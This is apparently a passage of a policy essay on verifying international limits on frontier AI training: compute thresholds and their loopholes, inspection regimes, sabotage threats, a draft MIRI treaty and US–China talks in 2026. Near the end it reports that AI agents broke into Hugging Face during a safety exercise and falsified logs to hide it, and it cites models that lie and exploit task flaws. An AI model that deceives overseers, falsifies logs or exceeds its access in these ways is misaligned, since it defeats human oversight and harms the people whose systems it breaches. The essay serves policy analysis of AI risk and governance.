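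Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor more sites and restrict more ordinary work. If they left it at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, so that progress in one did not undo the limits on another. Inspectors would then have to find out what researchers know and what they are working on, which compute limits were meant to avoid.

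### What a limit on training leaves out

A developer can make a model more capable after its original training run by letting it use more computation on each problem or by training it further. A developer can also use a large model to teach a smaller one. Ansari lists these methods among the loopholes in rules that count only the computation used in the original training run. Treaty drafters could count some of this later work, but they would then have to monitor far more activity, including businesses' everyday use of AI.

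Training can also be spread across several sites. Developers have usually kept their chips in one place because the chips must exchange so much data, but newer methods need less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but Scher and Thiergart already worry that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors could not safely ignore medium-sized sites.

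One possible remedy is to restrict the flow of data into and out of each group of chips, leaving enough to answer users' questions but too little for large-scale training. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* treats training methods that need little communication as a threat to this remedy, because they weaken the assumption that large-scale training needs more data flow than the limit allows.

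A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which anyone with access can copy. Destroying the original would not remove the copies, so inspectors have to detect a forbidden training run before it ends. A state that stole the weights of a forbidden model would gain its abilities without a training run for inspectors to detect, so arms control also has to include good computer security.

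The same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. A cluster that trains medical models one week could train a system for cyberattacks the next, which makes breakout very fast. At the speed assumed above, a lawful data centre with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and one with 100,000 chips could finish it in three. Inspectors who reviewed records once a month would learn of the three-day run only after the model existed. MIRI suggests designing chips that can run models but cannot train them. It notes that companies already sell chips that specialise in running models, but a determined state might still find a way to train models with them.

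### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better technology could leave less room for an agreement, even though it seems the obvious answer to these gaps. He imagines a modest deal in which the United States and China declare any training run above a threshold and allow it to be monitored. Both could keep developing AI without either surprising the other.

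In Daley's account, a state first worries about what its rival could learn from the monitoring. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if the rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected state therefore restricts what it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

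AI could help inspectors detect cheating, but it could also help them infer secrets and help cheats evade detection. Daley compares the political side of the problem with the test-ban talks of 1963, when the science did not settle whether there should be three inspections or seven.

Coe and Vaynman's model can show when he is right. In the earlier example, a range of detection rates supported a deal, but none did once inspections exposed twice as much militarily useful information. Better analysis of what inspectors see could have the same effect. But suppose the same technology also raises A's external detection rate from 30 to 50 percent, without giving A any other militarily useful information. B would then have to reveal less, and any detection rate between 67 and 80 percent would support a deal.

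Better monitoring can therefore help if it reveals more from outside, or hurt if it reveals more through the access that B has granted. Daley's pessimistic case is more likely for AI because, as forbidden runs need less computing power, governments will see less from outside and depend more on access.

Daley also concedes that monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading state expects a small lead to give it a lasting monopoly, it has little reason to give its rival any warning, whatever inspectors can see.

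### Confining what inspectors learn

The main technical reply is that a verification system could show whether a state is complying and reveal almost nothing else, as the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory did. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre to do this for AI. Daley calls the property "filterability" and makes it his first requirement. The inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on an inspector's promise to ignore everything else.

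Engineers have tried related ideas in commercial settings. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), an AI model works on several parties' private inputs in an environment that certifies each step, and a second model judges whether the answer leaks any of those inputs. In the tests in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the information an AI service sent to its provider exactly matched what the service had told the user it would send.

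These results show that software can confine and record some disclosures, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do so between two hostile governments. The second model's judgement is a prediction and may be wrong, and an intelligence agency could spend far more on defeating the system than a company's customer would. A filter also controls only the information that passes through it, so it cannot stop a rival from combining the answers with what its spies and satellites have found. Daley thinks that some leakage is unavoidable and that filtering has not been shown to be able to protect a frontier computing site against a hostile state.

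The two governments would have to agree on where to put the neutral data centre, and both would send valuable secrets to the same building. Harack and colleagues suggest that states begin by keeping AI computers away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. A state could do this without a rival's agreement, and it would make later inspections less dangerous.

Daley also wants scientists from both sides to test monitoring systems before negotiating positions harden, measuring both what the systems detect and what sensitive information they leak. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used. AI developers will not wait that long, so he proposes short rounds of testing, starting unofficially or within each country. Agreed results would make it harder for opponents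 to invent new technical objections whenever a deal came close, though governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Who would do the inspecting

Two rivals could inspect each other or have an international body do it. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other directly in 95 percent of the arrangements in two-party treaties. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals.

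Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a treaty with many members. It would be modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and investigate anything unusual. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have often been unwilling to accuse a state that has a powerful ally.

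Automatic triggers would have helped in some earlier disputes, but their value depends on a low rate of false alarms. A system that sent inspectors into military data centres every week on false alarms would soon lose its members. Large treaties have used institutional inspectors more often, but the historical data cannot show that such inspectors work better. An agreement between the United States and China alone would probably follow the older pattern, at least at first.

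Staffing would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of existing international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 and those of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate might need such engineers to judge whether a workload is what its owner claims, though not to count chips. It would also have to keep revising its methods because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the rules for chemical inspections have stayed largely the same since 1997.

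### Missiles, fissile material and germs

A large AI data centre, like a missile silo, is fixed in place and visible from orbit. A silo's purpose is clear once it is found, but a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether its computers are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Copying a trained model also costs almost nothing, whereas a second missile costs about as much as the first.

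Fissile material is a better comparison for chips. Both are scarce inputs made in a few plants, and inspectors can keep accounts of them. The number of sites is also similar at first. The IAEA works at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the size that might matter after two years of rapid progress. Bomb designers cannot cut the uranium they need by a factor of three every year. Uranium also gives off radiation, whereas a lost AI chip looks much like any other computer part.

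Biotechnology is the closest parallel to AI's problem of mixed use. Both have wide civilian use that is hard to distinguish from military use, the combination that made biological weapons so hard to inspect. Stolen model weights can also be copied, much as a stolen sample of a dangerous organism can be grown. The comparison fails for now because a frontier training run still needs thousands of specialised chips and a large supply of power, while equipment that hospitals and breweries already own is enough to grow bacteria. If computing needs keep falling quickly, verifying a limit on AI will become less like counting missile silos and more like searching laboratories, and an agreement that relied on visible data centres would have to change before then.

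## Whether rival states would accept limits on AI

Even with perfect inspection of AI data centres, a government that accepted a limit would want to know what would protect it if a rival broke the limit and succeeded. France could see many of Germany's violations in 1933, but it had no response that its former allies would support. An AI agreement would need an equivalent of a security guarantee, and what would work for a state depends partly on how close it is to the frontier.

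### The leader, the follower and the rest

The United States has the most capable models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China, in second place, is about seven months behind. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A common limit on training compute would set back the leader most, because it would remove the advantage of owning more chips.

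The limit would let China train on the same scale as the United States, but China would have to admit inspectors from a rival with better chips, and might stay behind in algorithms and data. In 1964, the Soviet Union refused a missile freeze that would have preserved a large American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the American broadcaster VOA. A follower with that belief will resist any limit that makes the gap permanent. But a leader that is only a few months ahead can be less sure of winning, so it has more reason to bargain.

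States without frontier AI developers lose little by promising not to build systems they could not build soon anyway. They depend on others for protection and for access to the technology. A few have leverage, especially the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make the chipmaking machines and chips that other countries need. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states, using sanctions against those reluctant to join. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council governing the agreement, so other states would have to trust rules they had not written.

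### A promise to defend states that abstain

The United States could promise to defend allies that forgo frontier AI, or it and China could jointly promise to defend every state that stayed below the limit. Scher and colleagues mention security as one inducement for joining. The promise would be more believable if the guarantor prepared in advance, as it does when it stations troops. It could place cyber-defence teams in the ally's power grid and banks, and agree with the ally on which attacks would bring help.

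An attack that uses AI may look like ordinary crime, and a state and the ally that guarantees its security may disagree about who was responsible. The League of Nations faced a similar problem when it tried to define aggression, and never solved it.

The larger difficulty is that the guarantor must be strong enough to help. If the attacker's AI could also defeat the guarantor, the guarantee would be worthless. A guarantor would therefore want to keep its own frontier AI, which is hard to reconcile with limits on that AI. Britain raised much the same objection in 1924, when its naval staff found that a disarmament treaty would require more ships.

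A promise of defence could persuade states such as Japan or Poland to leave frontier AI development to others. It could not reassure the United States or China about each other, because no third power is strong enough to protect either from the other.

### Guaranteed access to the benefits

Under the NPT, states that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer a similar exchange if the governments that control the best models and chips promised to supply them for permitted uses. This would raise the reward for complying, provided violators lost their supply. In the faster version of the closed-deal example, raising the surplus from 2 to 3 lowered the detection rate A needed from 63 to 33 percent.

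Suppliers could make the promise credible by placing chips on the recipient's territory, under inspection, or by handing over copies of a model's weights. Nobody can take the weights back once a state has them, but that state can also train the model further. Renting out access over the internet is safest for the supplier but least reassuring to the recipient, because the supplier can cut it off at any time.

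American policy in November 2026 shows why a country that buys American chips might worry about being cut off. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. A country that expected its supplier to cut it off would behave this way, but Bessent is not a neutral source, and orders may have been low for other reasons.

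Access also does not reduce a state's fear of attack. It compensates the state for lost growth, so it suits countries that want AI mainly for their economies.

### A threat to disable the violator's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that two rivals could manage without a guarantor if each threatened to sabotage the other's bid for dominance through AI. They expect this sabotage to begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate through cyberattacks to the bombing of data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear and to build data centres away from cities.

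For the threat to work, the rival must notice the project in time, be able to set it back by more than a few weeks, and be willing to risk retaliation. The rival must also leave the project alone if the other state stays within the limit, because a state that expects an attack either way has no reason to hold back.

A hypothetical example shows how the last two requirements conflict. Suppose an attack would do the attacker 20 units of harm and have a 50 percent chance of stopping the project. If the project would otherwise do 100 units of harm, attacking is worthwhile only when the attacker is more than 40 percent sure that the project is dangerous. If it would do 1,000, that threshold falls to 4 percent. The threat is therefore most believable when the stakes are so high that a state might also attack a rival that had kept its word.

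Inspection can reduce this danger. In the earlier example of clean searches, A's suspicion was 9 percent after one search and 1.6 percent after three independent searches. With damage of 1,000, A would attack after the first search but not after the third. Sabotage is therefore a poor replacement for verification, though it could serve as the punishment in an agreement that had inspectors.

Critics of the proposal doubt that governments would know when to act. A missile launch is a single event, but AI improves through many training runs and discoveries, and a government may see no clear line until a rival has crossed it. They also object to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for using a weapon, whereas they see attacking a country for what it is developing as closer to preventive war. Defenders can reply that a state can make a rival nervous without seeing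 everything it does, and that the prospect of losing a very expensive data centre might slow the rival down.

Past attacks on weapons programmes partly support the critics. Israel's strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 drove the programme underground, and the American bombing of 2025 left Iran with an option to build a bomb. AI developers could respond similarly by dispersing their chips and keeping copies of unfinished models elsewhere. The threat of attack might still deter for some years, as long as frontier training needs large, visible sites. It would lose force once the leader in AI had systems good enough to defend its own networks.

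### A project that rivals run together

Rivals could also agree to build the most advanced AI only in a joint project. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed something similar for atomic energy, with an international authority to own and run the dangerous plants. In an AI version, participating governments would promise to share the results and to build nothing comparable at home.

Staff from both countries would have to work throughout the project, and neither country should be able to run it alone. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. He does not assume such hardware will exist, and the verification plans that rely on today's chips do not depend on it.

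A shared project would make secret cheating less valuable, because each side would already have a claim on the best system. But one partner could copy the weights and leave, or the host country could seize the building. The scientists would take home what they had learned. The partners would also have to agree on what the system may do, including whether either could use it to spy on the other. And if the greatest danger is that nobody can control such a system, that danger would remain even though sharing removes the pressure of a race. Scher and colleagues therefore leave a globally monitored project for later, as one possible condition for lifting the limits they propose.

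### Does a leader that expects to win have any reason to sign?

One of Daley's doubts about AI monitoring was that a leader who expected a lasting monopoly would want no agreement. People who fear a loss of control reply that an AI system that escaped human control would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Scher and colleagues write that misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human interests, could permanently disempower humanity.

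Suppose the future is worth 100 to the leader and the follower together. If they race, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning everything. If they agree on a limit, they give up benefits worth 10 and have 90 to divide. A loss of control leaves both with nothing. The table shows the least each would accept instead of racing, depending on how likely it thinks a loss of control is.

| Leader's estimate | Follower's estimate | Leader's minimum | Follower's minimum | Left over from 90 |
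|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80 | 20 | −10 |
| 0% | 50% | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 30% | 30% | 56 | 14 | 20 |

When neither side worries about losing control, no division satisfies both, because a limit wastes 10 and, in this example, a race wastes nothing. This is true whatever the size of the lead. A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning would want 95 and the follower 5, which adds up to 100, but a limit leaves only 90 to divide. If the race itself wasted more than 10 on weapons or war, a deal could exist without any fear of losing control.

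A confident leader may therefore have reason to sign, but it would want most of the benefits of the deal, and the follower would have to supply them in some other form, such as trade concessions. Neither could be sure that the other would keep its commitments. A leader that cannot secure its share has good reason to keep racing.

The leader's beliefs also matter more than the follower's. An estimate of 12.5 percent is enough for a deal if only the leader fears a loss of control, but the estimate must reach 50 percent if only the follower does, because a state that expects to lose the race gives up little by avoiding it. Both thresholds would be lower if the governments thought a loss of control worse than losing to a rival. If it left each of them worse off by a further 100, a shared estimate of 3.3 percent would be enough, compared with 10 percent in the original example.

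The same belief reduces the temptation to cheat. In the first section's table, raising A's payoff for arming against a restrained rival from 8 to 12 turned the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its own secret project would destroy everything it hopes to gain, its expected payoff falls from 12 to 8.4, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint. A would then comply if it were confident enough that B would too, and inspectors could help give it that confidence.

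A promise from state B not to use its AI against state A has some value if A fears an attack, but it would not help in the same way if A fears that B will lose control of its AI, because B can be sincere and still be dangerous. An ally's promise to retaliate would not deter an accident either. Security guarantees therefore cannot replace verification against this danger, and a government that takes the danger seriously has more reason to demand inspections or threaten sabotage, even when it regards the other country as friendly.

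### A danger that nobody can inspect

Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot measure how likely a future system is to escape control, and experts disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues infer that a halt is necessary, but a government could equally point out that most respondents put the chance below 10 percent.

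Current systems provide some evidence. Scher and colleagues cite models that lie to users and exploit flaws in their tasks instead of doing what their developers intended. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents show that developers can lose control of agents for a time, but it is much harder to determine whether a more capable system could escape permanently.

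Such evidence can still change a decision. Suppose the leader in the table starts with an 8 percent estimate that the greater danger is real, and considers incidents like these twice as likely if it is. By Bayes' rule, its estimate rises to about 15 percent, which is above the 12.5 percent needed for a deal. A leader that started at 2 percent would rise only to about 4 percent and would still refuse the deal.

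Governments also have reasons to misstate their fears. A state that is behind in AI would benefit from frightening the leader into slowing down, so the leader will discount its warnings. A warning from the leader is more believable, particularly if the leader slows its own work to its own disadvantage. Proving that the danger has passed may be even harder. If a company claimed to have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, it would be asking its rivals to accept a scientific judgement from the organisation that stood to gain most from it.

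### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a full draft treaty for governments that have come to accept the danger. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. They think this could take decades.

The main limits apply to training compute. The last column of the table uses the speed assumed in the previous section, about 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100 chip.

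| Size of training run | Rule | Time that 16 H100 chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Less than 18 days |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

The draft would let owners keep no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Its upper limit on training computation is about a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

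The coalition would find and track chips using much the same methods as other proposals, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The United States and China could also verify compliance independently, which would reassure both but let each learn more about the other.

The agreement would restrict research too. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, in three years those 16 unmonitored chips could do in about ten weeks what takes 10^24 FLOP today. A single advance can exceed that yearly rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving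 cars.

They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. The record in Iraq and the Soviet Union supports the idea that scientists know what inspectors miss, but the most useful witnesses had already left those countries. Interviews with scientists who still live under the government being inspected are much weaker evidence.

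A state that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. As a last resort, the draft depends on something like the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Such a threat could work against a small country with one large data centre. It is less convincing against the United States or China, because each would have to enforce the agreement against the other, and both sit on the council that oversees it.

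Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. They concede that leaders might one day weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. This is the commitment problem again, and it has more time to arise during a long halt.

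They consider the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist. So they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, and adding restrictions as support grows. The difficulty comes when a state has to give up an advantage that it could not recover if the others went no further.

### When the limits should end

A state may refuse to sign a limit if it cannot later withdraw, but may also distrust a limit that lets others withdraw too easily. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris climate accord, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their provisions deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

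Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four standards, in order of importance: whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily everyone can see that it has been met, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. The first and third standards tend to conflict. Everyone can see when ten years have passed, but there may have been no progress on safety in that time. A council of experts could judge progress directly, but governments might not accept its judgement, and companies would have a large financial interest in influencing it.

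He recommends combining the two. The limit would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for developing AI safely. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, but leaves signatories unsure how long they are committing themselves for.

Another weakness of a fixed period, Finke warns, is that developers who expect the limit to lapse will use the time to prepare. The closed-deal example suggests that states might even cheat before it lapses. In its slower version, a permanent deal saved 2, and B would cheat despite perfect detection if the deal's remaining savings fell below 0.6, which happens when fewer than seven periods remain. Once both sides foresee this, the deal loses its value in earlier periods too, and may never start. A good chance of renewal prevents this, which is an argument for the successor organisation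 in Finke's plan.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to stay ahead.

The same four months' notice offers less protection against another signatory. A member that already had a lawful data centre of 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days. The notice would help its rivals only if that member obeyed the limit until the notice expired and the rivals could use the time. Longer notice would reassure them more, but it would make states less willing to sign, especially a leader only seven months ahead.

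### Restraint in 2026

AI companies have faced the leader's problem on a smaller scale. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. A company can admit evaluators without falling behind, but it can slow down safely only if its rivals do too.

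President Trump does not want to slow AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" is short for super intelligence, his preferred name for AI. He also said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

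The United States and China nevertheless held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to super intelligence.

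If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and an early explanation through the channel could stop it from retaliating. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Even then, the receiving government would need some reason to believe the reports.

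The United States and China disagree about where their talks on AI should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry supports the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua (2026), in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

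Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, however, mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

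Such a rule would also be very hard to verify. An inspector would have to know how a commander reached a decision, and a human who approves every AI recommendation within seconds might still meet the wording of the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The separate November exchange on AI risks was due on the 27th, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government is known to have announced results.

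The United States and China have announced no limits on training compute or capability. They have not agreed to declare their chips, admit inspectors or punish violations, nor have they offered protection or guaranteed access to states that abstain. Washington tightened its chip restrictions the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

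Gilad Abiri, writing for Caixin on 24 November, suggested a more modest next subject: what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such duties at home without showing the other its data centres. But developers would run pre-release tests after training, when the model already exists and someone can steal it. Such rules could make accidents less likely but would do little to reassure a government that feared the systems its rival had not released.
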